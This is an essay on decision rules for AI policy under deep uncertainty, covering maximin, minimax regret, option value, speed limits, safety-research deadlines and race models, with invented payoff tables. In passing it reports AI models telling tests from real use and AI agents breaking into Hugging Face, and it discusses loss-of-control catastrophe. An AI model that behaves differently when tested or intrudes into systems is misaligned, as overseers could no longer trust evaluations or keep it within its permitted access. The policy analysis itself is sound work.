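Savage also called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and pointed out that following it can mean ignoring any amount of evidence, according to the 1951 review as quoted in lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics. To see how using the table, suppose officials can test whether AI is dangerous, and the test is wrong only 1% of the time. They could choose Fast if AI passes and Stop if it fails. If AI is dangerous, this plan has an average payoff of −1, because AI passes by mistake one time in a hundred. Stop guarantees 0, so maximin still picks Stop, as it would with any imperfect test. The plan's largest regret is only 1,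 so minimax regret picks the plan.

### How the stakes change the answer

Minimax regret does not inherently favor moderate options, though its choice of Pace here may appeal to people who want to slow AI down without stopping it. The next table changes the payoffs of Fast and Pace and leaves Stop at 0.

| Payoffs | Largest regret of Fast | Largest regret of Pace | Largest regret of Stop | Minimax regret picks |
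|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 100 | 30 | 100 | Pace |
| Danger ten times worse (−1000 and −200) | 1000 | 200 | 100 | Stop |
| Benefits ten times larger (1000 and 700) | 100 | 300 | 1000 | Fast |
| Both changes together | 1000 | 300 | 1000 | Pace |

Maximin picks Stop in every row because the benefits don't affect its choice. Minimax regret's choice depends on which stakes are larger, and it can be more extreme than expected value in either direction. When the danger is ten times worse, minimax regret picks Stop, even though Pace has the highest expected value for an official who thinks the danger 10% likely. When the benefits are ten times larger, it picks Fast, even though Pace has the highest expected value for an official who thinks the danger 90% likely.

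Minimax regret doesn't settle the argument between people who fear extinction from AI and people who expect it to cure most diseases. Each side can enter its own estimates of the stakes in the regret table and get the policy it already favoured. Under this rule, pacing comes out best for people who think the two stakes are of similar size, provided that pacing would avoid most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. Someone who thinks stopping AI permanently would be as great a loss as extinction might well get this result.

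Minimax regret also requires more detailed value judgments than maximin. An official using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from worst to best. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities either, but the official still has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, even when the losses are of very different kinds, such as a pandemic and a decade without a cure.

Minimax regret sometimes selects a bad compromise. Suppose that pacing works poorly and scores −80 if AI is dangerous and 40 if it is benign. Its largest regret is 80, compared with 100 for Fast or Stop, so minimax regret selects it. Yet this version of Pace doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability of danger. An official who chose between Fast and Stop by tossing a coin would do better on average whether AI is dangerous (−50) or benign (50). Stewart's two-stage procedure would have removed this version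 of Pace at the first stage, because it isn't the best option on any estimate.

A better way to compromise is to split the population. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) considers a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better. Maximin gives everyone the same treatment. Minimax regret gives some patients one and some the other, in proportions that depend on how bad each mistake could be. If Fast and Stop were the two treatments, with the payoffs in the first table, each would go to half the patients, so only half would be harmed by the wrong choice. This works less well for AI, because if half the world's countries stopped and the other half went ahead, a catastrophe that began in the second group could still kill people in the first.

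### Adding an option that nobody chooses

Suppose officials are considering the first table when an industry group proposes a fourth option, Race, in which the government subsidises the fastest possible development. Its value is −200 if AI is dangerous and 190 if AI is benign.

| | Regret if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI is benign | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 100 | 90 | 100 |
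| **Pace** | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| **Race** | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Officials who follow minimax regret reject Race, which has the largest regret, but adding Race as an option makes them switch from Pace to Fast. Race raises the best payoff in the benign state from 100 to 190, which adds 90 to the regret of every other option in that state. Pace's largest regret therefore rises from 30 to 120. Fast's largest regret is in the dangerous state, where Race does not raise the best payoff, so it stays the same and is now smaller than Pace's.

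The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third, rejected option is available. Someone who prefers soup to salad shouldn't switch to salad on learning that fish is also available. Adding Race doesn't change what Fast or Pace would do to anyone, so it is hard to see why it should affect which of them is better. Maximin and expected value don't have this problem because they score each option by its own payoffs alone. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same contrast between regret and a version of maximin that uses a range of probabilities.

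Lobbyists could also exploit this to influence a government. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can be made the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option. People who want to stop AI could do this too, by proposing a crash programme to dismantle existing AI systems, with a payoff of 100 if AI is dangerous and −100 if it is benign. The largest regrets would then be 200 for Fast, 120 for Pace, 100 for Stop and 200 for the programme, so officials would reject the programme and choose Stop.

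*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding an option can change the minimax regret choice only if the new option is strictly the best in at least one state. A lobbyist therefore can't change the choice with an obviously inferior decoy, as shops are said to do with overpriced products, and has to propose a policy that would be best if the world turned out a certain way.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, answers Chernoff by denying that the condition is a virtue in itself. He argues that decision-makers care about doing well in the choice they actually face, not whether that choice is consistent with what they would have done from some other list of options. Manski would count as rational any rule that never picks an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Regret also measures how much is lost by not knowing the true state, which an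 official might reasonably care about. If Race is available and AI is benign, choosing Pace forgoes 120.

This is a good answer for a doctor choosing among three licensed treatments, because the list is fixed. It is less convincing in politics, where people compete to decide what is on the list. An official could accept only options that the government could really carry out, but people could still dispute whether those include a subsidised race that the legislature would probably refuse to fund. The choice between Pace and Fast could depend on whether that option counts, even though nobody intends to race.

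### When maximin is a reasonable rule

Savage's criticisms of maximin are strong, but the rule is sensible in some situations. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, most people would choose B, as maximin recommends.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner used this idea to defend a narrow version of the precautionary principle. The conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls, with a requirement of realism that Gardiner added. As Sunstein sets them out, officials should avoid the worst case when:

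1. they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept;
4. the threats they consider are realistic.

AI comes closest to meeting the third condition, since hardly anyone could accept human extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. The fourth is also fairly easy to satisfy if one accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2% to 10% for such a catastrophe. But using those estimates to show that the threat is realistic weakens the case for the first condition. Sunstein notices a similar puzzle in Gardiner's account, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability.

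If officials trusted the 2% and 10% as bounds, they might not need maximin. With the payoffs in the first table, Fast has the highest expected value at every probability in that range. If the danger is ten times worse, Fast is best only up to about 3.6%, and Pace is best for the rest of the range. These payoffs are invented, so neither result is a reason to go fast or slow. But the results show that a rough range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose an option, or at least rule one out, without a rule meant for complete ignorance.

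A permanent ban on advanced AI fails the second condition. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and a sick person waiting for a treatment cares a great deal about those gains. A small precaution, such as testing a model for a few weeks before release, meets the condition more easily because it sacrifices little. Gardiner's argument therefore supports modest precautions against an AI catastrophe much better than a ban.

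Whether maximin favors a ban depends on the worst case of stopping. The first table assumes that Stop guarantees 0. Suppose we add a third state in which AI is benign and a terrible pandemic is coming that only advanced AI could prevent. The payoffs in this state are 100 for Fast, 50 for Pace and −100 for Stop. The worst payoffs are now −100 for Fast, −20 for Pace and −100 for Stop, so maximin picks Pace. People who use maximin to argue for stopping AI therefore have to assume that nothing comparably terrible could happen for lack of it.

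Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. Jon Elster made a related argument against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says that the crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples. People seem to have underestimated what the world would lose by avoiding either technology. A ban on AI would fail the same condition, that the world loses little by avoiding the technology.

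### Sunstein and Farber on uncertain catastrophes

Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option does not apply to maximin, which always permits the option with the least bad worst case, or any option tied for it. He also doubts maximin because it is nearly trivial when the conditions above are fully met. A society should obviously remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if it can do so by giving up almost nothing. The hard cases are those in which removing the danger means giving up a lot, and the second condition fails in those cases.

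Economists commonly object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because it would give up any gain, however likely, to avoid a slightly worse outcome, however improbable. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when the uncertainty is complete, because calling an outcome improbable assumes information that the decision-maker lacks. The objection does hold if officials can put bounds on the probability. Someone who knew that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05% would be foolish to base the whole decision on it.

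Bounds on the payoffs can help too. In *breakeven analysis*, officials ask whether a policy would be worthwhile even at the least favourable end of the range. Sunstein imagines a technology, perhaps some use of AI, that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Officials shouldn't ban it, because the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails if the harms might include human extinction and the benefits might run to trillions of dollars, as people claim for the most powerful AI.

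Sunstein suggests a rougher test for these cases, in which officials consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. Officials can often judge both without knowing any probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is very large. If the loss were a matter of life and death and the gain were modest, maximin would be much more attractive.

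The number of threats also matters. A society might face ten or twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin and spends whatever is necessary to eliminate the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the rest, and could end up poor and still unsafe. Governments face this difficulty because they have to deal with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI.

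Despite these reservations, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. Sunstein accepts that societies may then take too many precautions. This argument doesn't prove that societies should adopt such measures, and Sunstein says that decision theory can't settle the hardest cases.

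The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, finds maximin "a blunt tool", particularly when precaution means forgoing large opportunities. Farber lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose probability is hard to estimate because nothing like them has happened before. Among the alternatives, Farber sees particular advantages in a rule known as *α-maxmin*, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

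score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist, who follows the maximin rule. Officials have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. Farber defends the rule partly on political grounds. These questions are simple enough for voters and legislators to follow, and they show elected officials the value judgements that a technical model would hide.

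Applied to the first table, the rule scores Fast at 100 − 200α, Pace at 70 − 90α and Stop at 0. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of the probability of danger. An official with an α below about 27% will choose Fast, one above about 78% will choose Stop, and anyone in between will choose Pace. So with only two states, setting α is as hard as setting a probability, and people who disagree about the probability will probably disagree about α too. The rule at least makes it clear that the number is an attitude and not a fact about AI. With more than two states, it also ignores all outcomes between each option's best and worst, including the ones officials understand best.

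Farber also describes *robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND. Analysts use a computer to test policies against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. This avoids relying on a single rule, but someone still has to decide which assumptions to test and what counts as acceptable.

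### The case for keeping cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that deep uncertainty, the starting point of these rules, is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking because officials can't avoid acting on probabilities. Someone may say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if they take the subway to work, they must think the chance is very small. Similarly, an official who chooses Pace from the first table acts as if the chance of danger were between about 27% and 78%. It would be better to state the estimate openly, so that others can criticise and improve it.

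Sunstein replies that choices may reveal what someone believes without showing that the belief has any basis. One could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. Another problem with the inference is that a person who followed minimax regret would choose the badly designed version of Pace, with outcomes of −80 and 40, and no probability of danger makes that the best choice. So people don't have to act as if they had probabilities. Phillips-Robins could fairly answer that this is a reason not to use minimax regret.

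The case for using numerical probabilities holds even if their defenders lose this argument. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. Officials who followed maximin would reject the drug. If they avoid this by ignoring threats below some threshold of plausibility, they need probabilities to set the threshold. Often no available policy eliminates the worst case. Every policy on pandemics leaves some chance of a terrible one, so officials can't use maximin to decide which policies to fund or how much to spend.

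Phillips-Robins concedes that expected value also has trouble with catastrophes. One reason is that some hazards have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme events are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected cost of climate change infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly everything it has on preventing it. Analysts can avoid this by capping how bad the worst outcome can be, but their answer then depends heavily on the cap they choose.

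Another problem is *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Suppose that Fast has a value of −1,000,000 if AI is dangerous. Stop then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in 10,000. No panel of experts can tell a chance of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000, yet the choice between Fast and Stop would depend on that difference. Phillips-Robins thinks good statistical practice removes some of the problem, because an analyst should trust an estimate less the more extraordinary its claimed stakes are. Officials should also be able to make a plausible case in words for any policy that relies on very small probabilities of very large effects.

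That is sensible advice, though it gives up some of the precision that made cost-benefit analysis attractive. Officials should be able to estimate and use probabilities for AI risks with a track record, such as fraud or faulty medical devices. For an AI catastrophe, they could still calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify a policy, without pretending to know the actual probability. They could then see what they are disagreeing about.

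### States that nobody has listed

All the rules so far need a complete list of states, which officials may not have when a technology is new. Dominitz and Manski address this problem in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (November 2026) by adding a *residual state*, r, meaning "none of the above".

They also give each state a *degree of membership*, μ, between 0 and 1, which measures how fully the state belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these values don't have to add up to one, so an official can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously. The rules then multiply payoffs or regrets by μ. Dominitz and Manski drop maximin because, if every payoff is positive, an impossible state (one with a μ of zero) gives every option a weighted payoff of zero. That is the lowest possible value, so maximin rates all the options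 as equally bad.

By definition, nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state. But officials may be able to put limits on how much better one option would do than another. Call the bolder option e and the safer one f, and suppose that e comes out ahead on the listed states. In the residual state, f does better than e by at least δ_L and at most δ_U. If surprises never favour the bolder option, δ_L is zero or more. Weighted minimax regret then picks the safer option when

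μ(r) × δ_U ≥ the largest value of μ(s) × [w(e, s) − w(f, s)] over the listed states

The left side is the most that officials could regret the bold option in the residual state, and the right side is the most that they could regret the safe option in any listed state. Dominitz and Manski present this as a way to make sense of the precautionary principle. They borrow from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin the idea that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only known risks will make the bold option look better than it is.

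For example, let Pace be the bold option and Stop the safe one, with the payoffs in the first table and a μ of 1 for both listed states. The right-hand side is then 70, the payoff lost by choosing Stop if AI is benign. If Pace could do up to 700 worse than Stop in the residual state, minimax regret picks Stop once μ(r) reaches 0.1. If Pace could do at most 100 worse, μ(r) would have to reach 0.7.

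The recommendation from the weighted version of expected value is harder to change. This rule adds up Pace's advantages over the listed states, which come to 50 (70 minus 20). It definitely favours Stop only if μ(r) × δ_L is at least 50. If the surprise might do no harm, δ_L is zero and the rule can't definitely favour Stop. For a δ_U of 700, Pace is definitely better as long as μ(r) is below about 0.07. Above that, the rule doesn't rank the two options, and officials need another way to choose.

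The argument for caution therefore depends heavily on the assumption that surprises are bad. That is reasonable for a gas accumulating in the atmosphere, but more doubtful for AI, which might bring benefits that nobody has thought of. If in the residual state Pace could do 800 better than Stop as well as 700 worse, minimax regret picks Pace at every value of μ(r). Officials also have to choose μ(r) and δ_U, and it is hard to see what evidence they could use to judge how seriously to take an unimagined state or how bad it could be. For now, the inequality is more useful for identifying where people disagree about AI than for settling the disagreement. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it difficult to choose μ(r), and plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful.

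### A climate policy chosen by minimax regret

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses minimax regret to work out how quickly the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions. Economists have many models of the costs of cutting emissions and of the damage from warming, but they disagree about how likely each model is to be right.

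The researchers assembled 100 models by combining published components, including five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models and five estimates of how warming damages the economy. They worked out the best path of emissions cuts under each model, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy assuming each model in turn was correct, making 10,000 combinations. A policy's regret under a given model was how much worse it did than the policy designed for that model.

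The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the combinations, it averages 2.6°C and goes as high as 5°C. If every model is given equal probability, the policy with the highest expected welfare reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret policy.

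Minimax regret favours fast cuts here because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets come from models in which warming keeps reducing economic growth, so the losses build up each year. The study is a real-world version of the row in which the danger is ten times worse, with the unequal stakes taken from published research.

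Aversion to regret may not explain the whole 30-year gap, because the candidate with the lowest *average* regret in Rennels and colleagues' analysis also reached zero emissions in 2050. If regret is in the same units as welfare, minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising average welfare over the same list of options, since every option's regret in a given state is measured against the same best payoff. Both methods should then have led to the same policy. But the equal-probability policy was not among the 100 candidates, and the researchers may also have converted welfare into regret in a way that changes the weights. Either could account for part of the gap.

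The result also depends on which models are included. The researchers had few models of the cost of cutting emissions, which they say limited how much of that uncertainty they could explore. Including more futures in which rapid cuts are ruinously expensive might have increased the regret from cutting too fast. Including deep uncertainty about climate tipping points, which they left out, might have increased the regret from cutting too slowly. Dominitz and Manski make a related criticism of earlier minimax regret studies, one of which used only six climate models. If warming could exceed every model's prediction, those studies were too optimistic, and adding a residual state would favour faster cuts.

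An AI version of the study would need models of how the speed of development affects the danger and the benefits. If officials had to guess at these effects, their guesses would largely determine the answer, as the invented payoffs do in the tables above. The climate study also keeps each policy fixed from the outset, even after decades of evidence about which model is right. A government that slows AI down can speed it up again later, but it may not be able to stop AI after letting it go ahead.

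## Irreversibility, learning and when waiting pays

The rules compared so far treat a policy as a one-time choice. But a government can hold a technology back for a year, review the evidence and then decide. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. It matters most when one of the choices is irreversible. Waiting here means delaying building or releasing the technology, not regulating it.

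Suppose a government must decide whether companies may install a new AI system throughout the economy. There are two periods, and in each the system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe or a loss of 30 if it is harmful. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and companies can't remove it once they have installed it.

If the government releases the system now, the average payoff in each period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, or 4 in total. Suppose instead that it waits for one period, and researchers use that time to find out whether the system is harmful. The government gets nothing in the first period and then releases the system only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more than releasing now, because it avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second period and gives up an expected payoff of only 2 in the first.

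If the researchers instead have only a 20% chance of detecting a harmful system, and the other numbers stay the same, the government will usually release a harmful system even after waiting. Waiting is then worth 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 3.2, which is less than 4, so the government should release the system immediately. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the research has more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a harmful system.

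The official in this example maximises expected value, so the argument for waiting doesn't depend on the precautionary principle, maximin or any special fear of the worst case. But it requires probabilities, including the probability that the research will find something, and under deep uncertainty nobody can supply them.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the example, the researchers learned about the system while nobody was using it. This is *learning by waiting*, in which information arrives as time passes. In *learning by doing*, people find out what a technology does only by building or using it. Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they rest on different assumptions about which kind of learning is available.

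Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and they suffer the damage permanently. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

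A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector won't be able to switch back, and L is the sector's loss if it can't. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years reduce the probability to about 8%, and 40 reduce it to about 3%. The economy should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the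 new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of the total.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. Permanent damage that grows at 3.8% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, times its current annual level. At 2.6% growth, the multiple is only about 70. The calculation also assumes that sectors that get stuck stay stuck forever. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find the opposite: faster growth calls for faster adoption. Their finding that adoption should be gradual is more robust, since it holds in both cases.

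In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They call this a simplification and defend it on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that only use reveals harm. If a harmful system is in use in a fifth of the economy, people have a one-in-five chance of discovering the harm before the next period, and if it is in use everywhere, they are certain to discover it.

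The table applies both assumptions to the example above. The chance of harm is 20%, and the first row assumes that research always finds any harm. The figures in brackets are average total payoffs.

| | Companies can remove the system | Companies can't remove the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by waiting** | Release it everywhere (10) | Wait (8) |
| **Learning by doing** | Release it everywhere (10) | Release it in two-thirds of the economy (4.7) |

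In the bottom right-hand case, releasing to another sector makes people more likely to discover the harm, but also leaves that sector stuck with it. A partial release balances the two effects. Waiting would be worth only 2, because nobody would learn anything in the meantime.

If companies can remove the system, learning by doing can justify a release that is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose the chance of harm is 30%. Releasing the system then loses 2 on average in the first period. But the government learns whether the system is safe and keeps it only if it is, which gains 7 on average in the second period, for a total of 5. With these payoffs, releasing the system is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. The first period is in effect an experiment on the public, and the average doesn't show that some people may bear a loss of 30 so that others can learn from it.

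Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and physical products, but less well for AI when its effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI in schools might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, and later give them better ways to learn. A short trial would show only the first effect. Evidence that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use also supports this view, because that ability makes laboratory results less informative.

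However, Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and correct. If the harm is a permanent loss of control over AI, society has no later chance to apply what it learned. Learning by doing can then help only if smaller failures come first and developers respond to them.

A supervised trial is a compromise between the two kinds of learning. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model this achieves the best possible outcome, while a tax on harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Like other sandboxes, theirs suits products with a known use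 better than general-purpose AI.

### An adaptive speed limit

Developers probably learn about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes, and they may know more than the regulator does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) models both features. In each period, one developer decides how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and its effects grow with its scale. Both the developer and the regulator learn about it in these two ways, and the developer always knows at least as much as the regulator.

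The developer is also more willing to take risks than society, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can respond with taxes, caps or both, and can base them on everything the developer has done so far.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the technology's scale in each period. The developer pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap. The regulator raises the cap over time, by an amount that depends on what it has learned. For example, it might let a developer double the computing power behind its largest model this year, then allow another doubling or none, depending on how that model behaves. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information.

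The first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. The guarantee covers every way the developer might be learning and every degree of willingness to gamble that the model allows. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat direct control by the regulator, and the speed limit does at least as well as direct control. If the developer knows more, it may decide to stay below the limit. Because it is more willing to gamble than society is, any news bad enough to hold it back would also make society want to go slower. The regulator therefore gains from leaving the developer free to do so.

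The second theorem concerns a regulator who can't make binding promises. A policy is *time-consistent* if, at every point, no other policy would do at least as well from then on in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the first theorem's guarantee. This is useful in practice because a developer that expects a regulator to back down has a reason to test the regulator.

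The guarantee resembles maximin, but only with respect to the developer. The regulator still uses expected value to decide how dangerous the technology might be, starting from a probability that it is bad and an understanding of how evidence about it arrives. Officials who lack these would know what kind of rule to adopt but not where to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to monitor and enforce them. Their model has no competing developers, so slowing one developer never helps another. The penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so nobody cheats.

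They also judge that a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This is a fair argument for learning by doing. But three years without serious harm are only weak evidence about dangers that would appear in much more capable systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month after the paper came out.

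### Waiting for safety research

Waiting is useful in these models because people learn more about the danger. It can also be useful because researchers have time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this second benefit out of their main model, although they think the speed limit would still be the best policy if a bad technology could become safe over time.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes safety research the main reason for delay. Gan considers an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The government would like to promise a *risk ceiling*, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. It would also like to promise a *development deadline*, which limits how many months late the company may reach any level of capability, so that a rival doesn't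 overtake it.

Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that the government doesn't know the amount but does know a minimum. The other inputs come mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals. Gan assumes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan calls these numbers judgments, not estimates, and notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower.

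No policy can keep both promises unless safety research is productive enough. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. In the central case, a company that used all its computing power for safety could halve it every 2.9 months and would need about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the central case, even devoting all 30 months to it won't be enough.

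Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first 30 months, which a company would find very hard to accept.

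A government that can promise only a ceiling on danger or a fixed timetable has to choose whether to leave the delay or the danger uncertain. Under a ceiling, the danger is fixed but the delay varies. In Gan's simulations, a company under the ceiling falls 25 months behind if safety research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Under a fixed timetable, the dates are certain but the danger depends on how well the research goes. A ceiling therefore suits a government that can tolerate a long delay, and a fixed timetable suits one with a rival close behind.

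Gan's ceiling on catastrophic risk, about 5% a month, is less protective than it sounds, because a company that stayed at the limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe.

Slowing down can increase the danger. Gan distinguishes the risk from each advance in capability from the risk from using a powerful model, which builds up every month. A slower company makes the same advances but spends more months using dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making the company do its research with older models raises it by about 17 points, because most of the extra months come late, when the models are most dangerous.

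Gan also compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The effect of a ceiling ranged from a fall of 74 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe to a rise of 24. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety reduced that chance under all ten sets, by between 15 and 71 points. This favours rules that guarantee safety work over rules that only slow development.

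The best time to pause also depends on how safety research progresses. If it is equally productive throughout, a year's pause works best at the very beginning, when it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But stronger models may make safety research more productive, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested, and lessons from early models may not carry over to later ones. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is after about nine months, though the resulting 27% chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing at once.

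### When a rival does not wait

With a rival, slowing down may be as irreversible as going ahead, because the rival can take the lead and keep it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in the interest of two rival states. Each state either races, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to take every precaution. Pausing slows a state down, but a state far enough ahead can pause and still win. The most important variable is how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with how good winning safely would be.

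Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a rival that stays safe is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a state that was otherwise certain to win by racing would get 0.85 − 0.15C on average. This is negative if C is more than about 5.7, so the state should then prefer to let its rival win safely. States that think catastrophe is this bad have a selfish reason to pause, but those that fear defeat more will race, especially when they are nearly level with their rivals.

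There are two possibilities in between. In the first, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In the second, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's caution makes the world safer if the leader still wins, but if the laggard wins, that caution has changed who leads, and the world still faces the danger from a state that cut corners.

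Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but think it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and has since called for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which show widespread concern but provide little evidence of how governments would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of defeat.

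*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern among companies that can adjust their speed continuously and see each other's progress. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can keep new capabilities secret for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

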